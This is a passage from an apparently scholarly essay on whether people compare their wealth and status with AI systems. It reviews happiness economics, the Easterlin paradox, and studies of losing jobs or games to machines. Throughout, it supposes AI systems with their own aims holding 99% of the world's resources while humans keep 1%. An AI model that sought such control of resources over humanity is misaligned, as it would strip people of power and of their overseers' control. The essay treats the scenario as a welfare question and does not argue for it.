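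On average, students preferred the city where they would rank higher. They would accept a 0.9% higher cost of living to be richer than one more percent of the city's earners. If a 1% rise in everyone else's pay lowers the rank of someone near the middle by about 0.4 percentage points, these choices imply a γ a little below 0.4, close to the Costa Rican estimate. This conversion is rough, and the estimate of the average effect of rank is so imprecise that the effect could be close to zero.

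The average also combines opposite preferences. Students who were married or in a long-term relationship, about two thirds of the total, clearly preferred cities where they would be relatively rich, while single students leaned towards cities where they would be relatively poor. Bottan and Perez-Truglia suggest that single students hoped to find richer partners there or to benefit from better public services. A rich AI system could pay for public services but would not improve anyone's chances of finding a richer partner.

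Rank was also far from the students' main concern. When Bottan and Perez-Truglia compared typical differences in each factor, the sense of purpose students expected from a programme influenced their choice about four times as much as their earnings rank in the city.

These results are compatible with Friedman's argument. The students were choosing between similar salaries, so even a modest concern for rank could affect their decision. Migrants to rich countries often gain so much income that the same concern would not stop them. The ratio formula, in which satisfaction is ln x − γ ln r, shows how large the concern would have to be to outweigh a gain in income. The incomes in the next table are invented, and each person compares themselves with the people around them after the change.

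| Change | Own income or wealth | Average of the reference group | The person gains if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from a poor country to a rich one | 10 times higher | 25 times higher | γ is below 0.72 |
| Move from a rich country to a poor one | 5 times lower | 25 times lower | γ is above 0.5 |
| Millionfold growth with a 1% share for humans | 10,000 times higher | A million times higher | γ is below 0.67 |

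Someone with a γ of 0.4 would move to the rich country and not to the poor one, but would still choose the city with the lower average income if two jobs paid the same. So migration is evidence against a very strong concern for relative position, but not against a moderate one.

Of the choices people make with real money, migrating to a rich country most closely resembles accepting a smaller share in return for growth. The threshold for accepting the trade is similar for a migrant and for humans who end up with 1% of a vastly larger economy. Many people willingly accept a lower position among their new neighbours in return for a large absolute gain.

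However, some migrants may not feel that they have lost standing, because they still compare themselves with relatives and former classmates at home. Such migrants rise in both absolute and relative terms by moving, so we can't infer from their decision how much absolute income they would give up for standing.

Migrants also choose for themselves, so people who would hate to be poorer than their neighbours can stay at home. A decision to let humanity's share fall would apply to everyone, including the minority who care too much about relative position to migrate.

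## Happiness data on other people's incomes

People who move to a richer place may not foresee that they will compare themselves with their new neighbours. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, cites the example of someone who buys a small house in a wealthy neighbourhood, partly because it impresses people in her old apartment building, but soon compares it with the bigger houses around her.

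Economists can avoid relying on such forecasts by asking people how happy or satisfied they are. They compare people with the same income and check whether those with higher-earning neighbours, colleagues or countrymen are less happy. If so, part of the value of income comes from how it compares with other people's. The data also give an estimate of γ that doesn't depend on anyone's choices. It is the happiness a person loses when others' incomes rise by 1%, divided by the happiness they gain when their own income rises by 1%.

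This reasoning works only if people with richer and poorer neighbours are otherwise alike and mean the same thing by "happy".

### Richer neighbours

Luttmer (2005) used a survey in which about 10,000 Americans rated their happiness from 1 to 7 in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. The main analysis has 8,944 observations of people who were married or living with a partner both times, and it matches them with average earnings in their area, which typically had about 150,000 inhabitants. Luttmer predicted those earnings from the area's mix of jobs and what the same jobs paid in other states. This keeps purely local events, such as a change of local government, from affecting both the earnings figure and people's happiness.

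Among people with the same household income, a doubling of neighbours' earnings went with a 0.14-point drop in happiness. A doubling of a person's own household income went with a gain of only 0.08 points. Both effects are modest. Unemployed people were 0.43 points less happy than people with jobs, about the loss the same analysis predicts for an eightfold rise in neighbours' earnings.

Taken literally, these figures give a γ of 1.7, which would mean everyone becomes less happy when all incomes rise together. Luttmer thinks the figure for own income is too low, because people report their income inaccurately and the analysis also controls for the value of their home. When he corrected for this using typical pay in each couple's occupations, the estimated effect of own income tripled and γ fell to about 0.76.

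That is well above the survey estimates. If AI systems count in the average, people with a γ of 0.76 would need about 4% of a millionfold larger economy to be as satisfied as they are today, so 1% would not be enough. But the margin of error is so wide that Luttmer could not rule out that own income and neighbours' earnings matter equally.

Richer areas may also be more expensive, or differ in other ways that make people unhappy. Luttmer found nearly the same effect when comparing areas within a single state in the same period. When he measured people's own income in a way that local prices could not affect, the effect shrank by about 40% but remained clear.

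Another possible explanation is that cheerful people tend to settle in poorer places. Luttmer tested this by following the same people over time, which removes fixed differences in temperament. The estimate stayed about the same size but became so imprecise that it was significant only at the 10% level. Among people who had not moved, the estimate was too uncertain to be informative.

People with rich neighbours might also apply a stricter standard before calling themselves happy, without feeling any worse. Luttmer therefore looked at questions whose answers depend less on such a standard. People with richer neighbours worried more about paying their bills and argued more often with their partners about money. They did not argue significantly more about children, sex or in-laws, and their average score on a scale of depressive symptoms, such as poor appetite and restless sleep, was no worse.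 This pattern makes it less likely that only their standard for happiness differs, though neighbours may also influence which expenses a family considers necessary.

The strongest sign that comparison is involved is that the effect was more than twice as large for people who socialised with neighbours at least once a month as for those who did so less often. Socialising with friends outside the neighbourhood made no such difference. If traffic or poor schools were to blame, they should also have affected residents who rarely socialised with neighbours. People also seemed to mind the earnings of neighbours with a similar education much more than those of other neighbours, though Luttmer had too little data to be confident of this.

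### Rank instead of the average

Boyce, Brown and Moore, in *Money and Happiness* (2010), tested whether people compare their incomes with an average. They used data on about 12,000 British adults from 1997 to 2004 and ranked each person's income within a comparison group. Rank predicted life satisfaction, and once they accounted for it, neither the person's own income nor the group's average had any effect. People also gave more weight to those above them than to those below.

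On this view, raising everyone's income would not make people happier. The Vox article *Can money buy Americans happiness?* describes a 2023 US study with a similar result. The study followed the same people over time and found that they tended to become happier when they moved up the income distribution, even if their income hardly changed, but not when their income rose without improving their position.

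Later British data support a weaker conclusion. *Income Status and Life Satisfaction* (FitzRoy and Nolan, 2021) used a large panel covering 1996 to 2017 and found that rank, household income and the average income of the reference group usually all mattered, with marked differences by age and between workers and pensioners. The studies may disagree partly because the three are hard to separate. A large raise increases a person's income, their rank and their income relative to the average all at once. The claim that position has some effect is therefore much more secure than the claim that absolute income has none.

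### Norway's online tax records

In 2001, Norwegian tax records became easy to search online, so people could look up what their neighbours, colleagues and relatives earned. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) used survey data from 1985 to 2013 to measure how this affected the well-being gap between richer and poorer Norwegians. The gap in happiness grew by 29%, and in life satisfaction by 21%.

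This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between districts. People in rich and poor districts differ in their schools, prices, jobs and perhaps temperaments, and researchers can't be sure they have controlled for every difference. Online publication changed what Norwegians knew about one another's incomes but left the incomes, and what they could buy, much the same. If income mattered only for what it buys, the gap should not have widened. Something else could have made money more important to Norwegians around the same time, so Perez-Truglia used several methods to isolate the effect of transparency.

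The result also gives a rough minimum for γ. Suppose satisfaction is

a ln x + b ln(x/r)

where a is the weight on a person's own income x, and b is the weight on its ratio to the reference group's income r. This is the ratio formula in another form, with γ = b/(a + b). The gap between two people with the same reference group is proportional to a + b. If publication raised b and left a unchanged, a 29% wider gap means that at least 0.29/1.29, or 22%, of the new total came from comparison. For life satisfaction, the minimum is 17%. The true values would be higher if Norwegians already compared incomes before 2001, as they surely did.

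These minimums are close to the 0.164 that Bottan and colleagues estimated from people's predictions of others' choices, and well below Luttmer's figure.

Standing could explain the wider gap in at least two ways. Poorer Norwegians may have been unhappy to learn how far behind they were (self-image), or unhappy that others could now find out (social image). People may also have changed how they answer the questions, since someone who discovers that others earn far more may give their own life a lower score without feeling worse from day to day.

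Whichever explanation is right, other people's incomes affected people more once they were easy to see.

### The Easterlin paradox

If comparison explained most of the value of income, making everyone richer would do little for average happiness. The American economist Richard Easterlin reported something like this in 1974, and the pattern is now called the Easterlin paradox. At any given time, richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, and richer countries are happier than poorer ones. But over long periods, countries whose economies grow faster do not become happier faster.

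*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) reviews five decades of argument and concludes that the paradox holds. O'Connor is not neutral, having written the most extensive recent study of the paradox with Easterlin, published in 2022. That study covers up to 123 countries, and even its largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of economic growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point.

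An extra 1% of growth a year for a century makes a country only about 2.7 times richer than it would otherwise have been, so a gain of one point from it is large. Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?*, by Oparina, Clark and Layard, reports that in the Gallup World Poll, which covers more than 150 countries, doubling a person's household income goes with a rise of about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. At that rate, becoming 2.7 times richer would add only about 0.4 points. The estimate that O'Connor offers as a sign of how little growth achieves is therefore more than twice the effect of income on individuals.

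O'Connor's case is stronger on statistical grounds. The century figure comes from the largest of several estimates, and the 2022 study found no statistically significant link between growth and happiness in either developed or less-developed countries. The data therefore don't show that growth makes people happier, but they don't rule out a substantial effect either.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers made the best-known attack on the Easterlin paradox in 2008. According to Plant's summary in *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* (2022), they claim that the paradox is an illusion and that growth does make people happier. They argue partly that happiness rises with income about as steeply between countries as within them. If people cared only about their position within their own country, Norwegians would be no happier on average than Nigerians. Plant examined the dispute and sided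 with Easterlin.

Easterlin argued that rich countries are happier because they had a head start. The countries of northwestern Europe industrialised first and were also the first to introduce policies that support happiness directly, such as worker protection and a social safety net. In his view, wealth and happiness then spread through the world in a similar pattern without one causing the other. O'Connor compares this to life expectancy, which is higher in rich countries today, although Easterlin credited the improvements to advances in health and sanitation that did not depend on GDP. This explanation may be right, but it would mean that something other than rank makes whole countries happier. It also doesn't explain how poor countries would pay for a safety net.

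The dispute about changes over time is mostly about which changes to count. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so data from only a few years can show happiness and GDP rising together even if neither has a lasting effect on the other. Easterlin therefore recommended periods of at least ten years, and preferably longer, to cover a whole business cycle. He and O'Connor also treated 13 formerly communist countries separately. Surveys there began after the collapse of communism, so they record the recovery but not the fall in happiness that probably came before it.

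O'Connor offers Nigeria as a counterexample to the reply, often made by critics, that growth helps the poor even if it no longer helps the rich. Nigeria's GDP more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell. In India, happiness stagnated despite similarly strong growth.

Oparina and her co-authors use Gallup data for 2009 to 2019 and reach a different conclusion. They find a significant link between growth and happiness in low- and middle-income countries, but not in high-income ones. They admit that ten years is a short period for judging long-run trends. O'Connor adds that Gallup asks people to place their lives on a ladder, which may make them think of wealth and power and so strengthen the apparent link with GDP.

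The two sides thus agree more about rich countries than about poor ones, and rich countries are more relevant to the question of what AI could add to lives that are already comfortable. But the growth in these data is much smaller than what AI might bring. According to the Vox article, the typical American household's income has risen by 26% since 1996 and is more than twenty times that of a typical family in Bangladesh. Americans are hardly happier than they were in 1996, but they are much more satisfied with their lives than Bangladeshis are. The effect of a 26% rise may be too small to detect among everything else that happened in those years.

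### Why growth might leave happiness unchanged

Even if the paradox is entirely real, it doesn't follow that people have relative values. Several other processes could keep average happiness flat while incomes rise, and they have different implications for humanity's share of resources.

| Explanation | Why average happiness stays level | Would preserving humanity's share help? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison that includes AI systems | The standard rises with everyone's wealth | Yes |
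| Comparison among humans only | The standard rises with other people's wealth | No, because all humans gain together |
| Adaptation | People get used to what they have | Only for a while |
| Offsetting harms | Other parts of life get worse | Only if it prevents those harms |
| Rescaling | People feel better but judge by a stricter standard | Yes, so far as it makes people richer |

Adaptation means that people judge their lives against their own past. A family is delighted with its first car and a few years later takes it for granted. Adaptation would keep happiness flat as incomes rose even if nobody knew what anyone else earned. However, if people adapted completely, those who had been rich for decades would be no happier than those who had always been poor. Comparison with other people explains why the rich are happier than the poor in the same country, since the rich are always ahead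 of someone, and why happiness stays flat when everyone's income rises, since nobody gets further ahead. O'Connor thinks both processes probably play some part.

Harms that offset the benefits of growth are easy to find but hard to measure. O'Connor's examples include congestion, pollution and declining trust between people. In China, rising unemployment and cuts to the welfare state seem to have cancelled the benefit of very rapid growth. Some researchers suspect that growth damages things people enjoy for free, and that people then work and spend more to make up for the loss, which drives more growth.

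Rescaling is a change in what people mean by their survey answers. Luttmer gives the example of people who call themselves happy only if they are doing better than is typical in their society. If everyone's life improves equally, the same number will call themselves happy as before, although all of them are better off. Similarly, "very happy" may have meant something different to an American in 1980 than it does today. If rescaling explains the paradox, growth has made people better off without raising the happiness they report.

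Recent American data count against explaining happiness entirely by comparison with other people. When prices surged after the Covid pandemic, American wages bought less, but income inequality also fell, so the typical worker's relative position arguably improved. Life satisfaction nevertheless dropped sharply, as the Vox article points out. People seem to have minded being poorer than they had recently been, which fits adaptation to their own past incomes better than comparison with other people's.

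Average happiness can also change for long periods. Most countries in Easterlin and O'Connor's data became happier, though not in proportion to their economic growth, and Easterlin credited full employment and safety nets with raising happiness. He thought people adapt less, and compare themselves with others less, in health and family life than in income. If he was right, AI could make everyone lastingly happier by curing diseases, even if it raised no one's rank. A small share of a vast economy might pay for the cures, though protecting full employment could be harder.

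### When richer neighbours make people happier

Richer neighbours can also raise a person's well-being. In Moving to Opportunity, a randomised American experiment that Luttmer mentions, people who moved to less poor neighbourhoods reported less psychological distress. Luttmer concludes that for mental health, the benefits of a richer area, such as less crime, outweigh any harm from comparison. The negative effect of neighbours' earnings in his own data is presumably net of these benefits, so comparison alone could do more harm than his estimates suggest.

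Other people's success can also be a sign of one's own prospects. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the next lane starts moving, drivers still stuck cheer up because they expect their own lane to move soon. *Positional Concerns through the Life Cycle* (Akay and Martinsson, 2012) found signs of this in about 150,000 observations from a German panel running from 1984 to 2009. Higher incomes in their reference group lowered young adults' satisfaction little or not at all, and may even have raised it. The negative effect grew with age. A separate survey that asked Swedish adults to choose between imaginary societies also found that concern for relative income increased with age.

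Akay and Martinsson prefer the explanation based on prospects, because a 25-year-old can still hope to earn what others earn and a 70-year-old usually can't. Studies in developing countries and those leaving communism have had mixed results, perhaps because people in a rapidly changing economy learn more about what is possible from a neighbour's new wealth. Akay and Martinsson also mention altruism as an explanation, but think it likely only in poor and very cooperative societies, such as some Chinese villages.

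Rich AI systems could have the same encouraging effect early on, if people took them as a sign that everyone would soon be rich. The effect would presumably fade for anyone who came to think human incomes would not rise.

Whether growth makes people happier also seems to depend on who benefits. O'Connor cites research by Mikucka and colleagues on 46 countries, which found that growth was more likely to accompany rising happiness when income inequality was stable or falling and when people's trust in one another did not decline. An AI boom that made a few people immensely rich would fail the first condition even if humans kept control of everything.

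### From neighbours to machines

The "others" in all these data are human. Researchers usually don't know whom people compare themselves with, so they assign reference groups by region, age or education. Akay and Martinsson report that asking people directly gives similar results. Neither approach has measured how happy people are when a machine, or a population of machines, owns more than they do.

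Luttmer's estimates can show how much depends on this. Suppose again that total wealth grows a millionfold and humans keep 1%, so that each person is ten thousand times richer. The next table applies two versions of his results to that change, in points on his seven-point scale. In the simplest version, own income and the local average have equal and opposite effects. The other version corrects for misreported income.

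| Estimates | AI systems count in the average | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest version (γ = 1) | 0.9 lower | No change |
| Corrected for misreported income (γ = 0.76) | 0.5 lower | 0.8 higher |

The exact numbers are unreliable because they extrapolate from differences between American districts to gaps thousands of times larger. But the same strong concern for relative income that makes abundance disappointing is a reason to preserve humanity's share in only one of the two columns. If only humans count and γ is 1, people would be exactly as happy with 1% of the new economy as with all of it.

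## Whether people compare themselves with machines

Concern for status gives people a reason to preserve humanity's share of resources only if they compare themselves with AI systems, because otherwise AI's holdings don't affect their satisfaction. Psychologists and economists have studied how people react when machines take their jobs, beat them at games or work beside them. Most of this research suggests that people mind losing to machines less than losing to other people, though some clearly do mind.

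### Why people choose similar rivals

In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people want to know how good their abilities are and, when they have no objective test, compare themselves with others to find out. In his theory, people mostly choose others of about their own level, and the tendency to compare weakens as the gap in ability widens. A chess beginner, for example, doesn't judge their progress by playing a grandmaster, because they would lose whether or not they had improved.

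Later versions of the theory, which *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* (2026) summarises, add that the ability has to matter to the person and that the comparison has to be informative. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, but weightlifters learn nothing about their own training from comparing themselves with it. The psychologist Abraham Tesser added that closeness matters. In his account, losing to a friend or sibling hurts if the skill is central to how you see yourself, but otherwise you may feel proud of them. People who think of AI as a human achievement might feel some of that pride.

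Festinger's theory suggests that people feel most threatened by machines at about the time the machines overtake them. A translator would have dismissed early translation software, worried when it became about as good as a colleague, and perhaps stopped comparing once it was far ahead. If wealth works the same way, an AI system that earned slightly more than you might bother you more than one that owned a galaxy. But Festinger was writing about abilities and opinions, so applying his theory to wealth is a guess. The nearest evidence on income is Luttmer's tentative finding that people are bothered most by the earnings of neighbours with a similar education.

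Making machines more like people should also encourage comparison. Wang, Kim and Kim (2023) studied human-like robots, job insecurity and social comparison. In a summary of their work, the University of Hong Kong advises managers who want to reassure staff to give robots fewer human features and explain how robots differ from people. An AI system that converses like a colleague may therefore seem more like a rival than a robot arm does.

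### Losing a job to a robot

In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked whether people would rather lose their job to a robot or to another person. They ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), from the Technical University of Munich, where two of them worked.

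Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes the basic design. Participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to imagine being an employee about to lose their job, and others to judge the decision as outsiders.

*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 40% of people who imagined losing their own job wanted humans rather than robots to take over the jobs, compared with 67% of outsiders. Big Think describes a study of 300 people in which the figures were 37% and 62%.

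Granulo and colleagues explain this in terms of self-worth. Participants found a robot successor less threatening than a human one to their sense of who they were. If a new employee takes your job, your employer has apparently decided that this person is worth more than you. If a robot takes it, you can still think of yourself as good at your job compared with other people. The same participants saw robots as the greater threat to their economic future, but when their own job was at stake, the threat to self-worth mattered more. Fuchs concluded that people who lose jobs to robots need new skills more than help with their self-esteem.

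The threat to self-worth was also lower when the successor was a person who relied on technology such as AI. That successor is human, so similarity alone can't explain the result. People may care less about what kind of rival they have than about whether the rival's success reflects badly on them, and an advantage from a machine doesn't show that its user is more talented.

These studies show that losing a job to a robot threatens self-worth less than losing it to a human, but not that it poses no threat. Four in ten participants would still rather be replaced by a human in their own job. Most participants were imagining losing their job, although TUM reports similar effects among people who had recently become unemployed. In 2019, few office workers had encountered a machine that could do most of their job.

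### Envy and rivalry in experiments

Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, had people work on a simulated assembly line in groups of three. In some groups, a robot that worked as well as an average person replaced one of the people. Some participants earned a third of the group's output and others earned only what they produced. People worked less hard alongside a robot under both pay schemes, especially when they shared the output.

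When workers share the output, they may slack because a robot gains nothing from their effort. But people also worked less hard with a robot when they were paid only for their own output, which Corgnet and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of envy. An envious worker speeds up to avoid earning less than a human colleague, but has no such reason to keep up with a robot. This evidence is indirect because the researchers infer envy from effort, and the robot's performance was only average. It may also matter that a robot on an assembly line has no use for a wage.

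A newer experiment separates how a machine behaves from what people believe about it. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, recruited 1,395 people to play 30 rounds of an auction for a prize worth 100 points. Both bidders pay their final bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Someone who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 by stopping, but only 5 by winning at 105, so bids can climb well past the prize's value.

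Some descriptions told participants that their opponent was, or might be, a human, an AI trained to imitate humans, or an AI trained to play optimally. Other descriptions were only "an AI" or "an opponent". All the descriptions were true, and participants faced each kind of opponent under several descriptions, so Ferraz and Houf could estimate the effect of the description separately from the effect of the kind of opponent.

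When participants faced a human but knew only that they had an opponent, the median price was 56 points. Mentioning a human raised it by 6.7 points, while mentioning an optimal machine lowered it by 8.8. Mentioning just "an AI", or an AI that imitated humans, had no detectable effect. The descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their bid when they were already winning, which looks more like rivalry than a reaction to falling behind.

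This is consistent with the idea that people compete harder against humans, but not with the idea that they treat all machines alike. People may also be reluctant to compete with an optimal machine out of caution, because a bidding war with an opponent trained to win is risky. Ferraz and Houf measured bids, not envy or self-esteem. Most participants also guessed that they had played against an AI.

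Other research suggests that losing to AI does hurt. In *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, 797 people imagined having just finished a poker tournament in which they did as well as, or worse than, a human or an AI opponent. They then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task. People were more willing overall to work with an AI than with a human. But if the AI had beaten them, they trusted it much less and even rated it as less competent.

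HIIG attributes this lower trust to envy, self-doubt and threatened self-esteem, which seems to conflict with the findings of Granulo and Corgnet and their colleagues. But people can distrust a winner without envying it, and since good poker players bluff, they might reasonably doubt the winner's integrity. Bluffing wouldn't explain why they also doubted its competence, which does look like a way of protecting their pride. The results are compatible if losing to AI hurts but losing to a person hurts more. Futurism's *New Research* describes another experiment in which people found losing repeatedly to a robot demoralising, and one reported feeling "very stressed".

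AI can also make people feel better about themselves if they think it is worse than they are. PsyPost describes experiments in which people felt more confident in their own creativity after seeing creative work labeled as AI-made than after seeing work labeled as human-made. The label made no difference for a factual explanation of rain, because people thought AI and humans were equally good at factual writing. So people sometimes compare themselves with AI, at least when the comparison is flattering. The boost in confidence should disappear if they come to see AI as the better writer of stories.

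Machines may also make people care more about their rank among humans. PsyPost reports research by Feng Yu and colleagues in which exposure to highly capable robots made people feel less in control of their lives, which made them want clearer social rankings. Someone who reacts this way might compete harder for a promotion without comparing their salary with a robot's.

### What happened in chess and Go

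IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. Yet the world championship is still a contest between humans. When Gukesh Dommaraju won it in 2024, the two players shared a prize fund of $2.5 million.

Interest in chess has grown since Kasparov's defeat, as The Economist noted, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Lockdowns during the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* probably explain much of the recent growth. Chess programs also helped by letting amateurs analyse their own games and follow those of experts. Nobody knows how popular chess would be if computers had stayed weak, but their victory did not make human titles worthless.

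Rules partly explain this. Chess organisations bar programs from human tournaments and punish players who secretly consult them, so even a program far stronger than the champion can't take the champion's title, prize money or place in the rankings.

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Professionals still compete for human titles, and Ke Jie kept competing after AlphaGo beat him in 2017, when he was the top-ranked player. But Lee retired in 2019, and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game.

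Lee's reason for quitting directly supports the argument from standing, because he measured himself against a machine and being the best human was not enough for him. He made this comparison despite the machine's enormous lead, which Festinger's theory suggests would have stopped him. He may have had other reasons, since younger players had already overtaken him and he had fallen out with the Korean players' association. Most other professionals kept playing.

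Lee was also unusual because he had first place to lose. A club player already knew that many players were stronger, and AlphaGo was one more. Similarly, the world's richest person might mind an AI system taking first place, but about four billion people are already richer than someone in the middle of the world's wealth distribution.

### The survey of young mathematicians

Mathematicians are at an earlier stage than chess players, because AI began solving major open problems only in 2026. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

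Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, also reports that about 77% of respondents felt less motivated to do research because of AI, compared with 10% who felt more motivated. If AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 respondents would be "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy". Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey is an informal check, not rigorous data. They circulated it through colleagues and group chats, so it may have attracted people with strong feelings about AI.

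These answers could reflect several different losses:

- **Career prospects.** About 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job. One respondent worried that universities would rather spend $2,000 on AI for a professor than $40,000 a year on a postdoc. A person who didn't care about status at all would mind this.
- **Rank among other mathematicians.** A PhD student who avoids AI complained that students who use it have more publications. Another respondent feared a "class struggle" between those who can afford the best models and those who can't. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17% of respondents pay $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription.
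- **Standing relative to AI.** One respondent felt that AI had "cheapened" papers they had spent countless hours on. Another felt insulted when professors asked them to check AI-generated proofs, because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker".
- **The work itself.** DeepTech reports that respondents most often gave deep understanding and beauty as their reasons for doing mathematics, ahead of solving problems. More than half would leave the field if their main creative task became explaining proofs that AI had found.

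Only concern about standing relative to AI supports the premise that machines belong to the reference group, and it is easy to mistake distress at losing the work itself for this concern. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* (2026) describes a threat to identity that arises when people can no longer do the activities that express who they are. A mathematician who loves finding proofs would suffer that loss even if nobody ranked mathematicians, and would suffer it just as much if another person, rather than an AI, supplied all the answers.

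The question about AI solving a respondent's problem doesn't separate these losses either. Someone who is beaten to a proof loses a publication, the pleasure of finding it and perhaps some pride. It would help to ask the same people how they would feel if a human rival solved the problem first. If they would be just as unhappy, they would not be unhappy because the winner was a machine.

In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026), an established mathematician, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him "at this stage in my career". This may also be evidence that standing relative to machines isn't the main problem, since established mathematicians have more standing to lose and should feel the problem too. But Baker is only one person, and AI may not be able to take away the reputation of a mathematician with a long list of theorems.

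Machines are harder to keep out of mathematics than out of chess. A chess federation can ban computers from a tournament, but once AI has proved a new theorem, no human can be the first to prove it. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that mathematicians give up their "ownership culture", in which status depends on priority and publication records. They suggest giving more weight to understanding, judgement and communication, and hiring people partly on the basis of talks and discussion. Mathematicians would still compete with one another, but less often over results that AI could prove first.

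AI systems bidding for land would be more like the mathematical case than the chess case, because people can lose a beach to them without comparing themselves with machines.

### Tools, owners and the people behind them

In chess and mathematics, machines outperform people but own nothing. Whether their wealth would affect people's standing depends on who controls it.

| Who controls the wealth | Humanity's share | Whom people would compare themselves with |
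|---|---|---|
| All humans equally, using AI as a tool | 100% | Other people, who are as rich as they are |
| AI systems with their own aims, which hold 99% | 1% | Other people, and AI systems only if they count as rivals |
| Ten thousand humans, whose AI systems hold 99% | 100% | Other people, including the owners |

Even as a tool, AI can change how people rank against each other. A program that lets an average lawyer write as well as the best one removes the best lawyer's advantage. But humanity's share of resources stays at 100%.

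If a few humans own the AI systems, the comparison is again between people, who can feel poor without seeing machines as rivals. The owners' wealth might do little damage to other people's self-worth, since participants in the job studies felt less threatened by a person whose advantage came from technology. But people could still resent that wealth. Zizzo and Oswald's players readily destroyed money that others had received as a gift, and a fortune that came from owning the right shares at the right time could look much like a gift.

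People seem to care whether a machine's earnings go to a person. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis tested this in an online experiment with 1,198 people, reported in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*. In one game, participants decided how much money to send to a machine. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, they were willing to share almost twice as much when they knew another person would receive the machine's earnings as when they knew nothing about where the money went.

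Von Schenk and colleagues measured generosity, so it is only a guess that envy works the same way. If it does, people would envy AI wealth most when they thought of its human owners. They might also assume that it had human owners, because most valuable machines today belong to someone. People would then see an AI system with its own aims as a rival only once they believed that it kept what it earned and wanted it for some purpose.

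### How to test reactions to AI wealth

Studies of skill and jobs do not measure how people would react if AI owned most of the world's resources. People who lose at poker or lose their job to a robot learn something about their abilities or their prospects. In the opening case, everyone is ten thousand times richer, and the question is whether they would mind that machines have far more.

An experiment could extend the income surveys by varying the wealth of humans and of AI systems separately. In the ratio formula, that means giving each group its own degree of positionality:

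u = ln x − γ_H ln r_H − γ_A ln r_A

Here x is what a person has, r_H is what the average human has, and r_A is what AI systems have. Existing surveys estimate only γ_H. The premise that people compare themselves with machines holds only if γ_A is above zero.

Suppose you are a participant choosing between two futures. In the first, you are 100 times richer than today and AI systems own 99% of everything. In the second, you are only 90 times richer, but AI systems own half as much as in the first, and nobody uses the other half. Other people's wealth is the same in both. You would give up a tenth of your wealth to halve that of AI systems, so under this formula you would choose the second future only if your γ_A were above about 0.15.

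The researchers would have to rule out other reasons for that choice. They would need to tell participants that prices, public services, political rights and physical safety were the same in both futures, and check that participants believed it. Otherwise, someone might choose poorer AI systems because they seemed less dangerous. The researchers could also randomly assign who owned the 99%: AI systems with their own aims, ten thousand humans, or a fund that paid everyone equally. If people gave up wealth to make the ten thousand humans poorer but not to make the AI systems poorer, machines would be outside their reference group.

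An experiment with real money could adapt Zizzo and Oswald's game. Human players and AI agents would each build up a balance, and the agents could spend theirs only on computing time for their own projects. Players could then pay 10p to destroy £1 belonging to either a human or an agent. In a second version, a person would receive the agent's balance. Comparing the two versions would show whether players were reacting to the machine or to a person behind it.

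Even a careful experiment would ask people about AI wealth they have never seen. In Norway, the link between income and happiness grew stronger once people could look up one another's earnings, and AI wealth might also matter more to people once they encountered it every day. Researchers could repeat the experiment as AI systems began to hold property, and compare places where the public could see those holdings with places where it could not.

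## Rivalry between groups and nations

Someone who doesn't mind being poorer than any particular machine may still want humanity as a whole to stay ahead of machines. Football fans are pleased when their club wins the league, even though their own lives stay the same. Humanity's share of resources is a total for the species, so wanting humanity to stay ahead would support preserving that share more directly than an individual's concern for rank would. The closest evidence comes from experiments on small groups and from how nations treat their rivals.

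### Minimal groups

In 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel described experiments on how little it takes for people to favour their own group. He divided British schoolboys into two groups on a trivial pretext, such as whether they had overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a screen. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, the boys then awarded points to other boys in either group, but never to themselves. They expected the points to determine each boy's pay.

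In one version of the task, every extra point for a boy in their own group came with two extra points for a boy in the other group. These are some of the available choices:

| Own group's boy | Other group's boy | Own group's lead | Own group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 88% |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 55% |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 52% |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 50% |
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 43% |

A boy who wanted his group to earn as much as possible would choose 19 for his group and 25 for the other, which also gives the largest total, while a boy who wanted his group to be as far ahead as possible would choose 7 for his group and 1 for the other. This resembles the choice between fast growth with a smaller human share and slow growth with a larger one.

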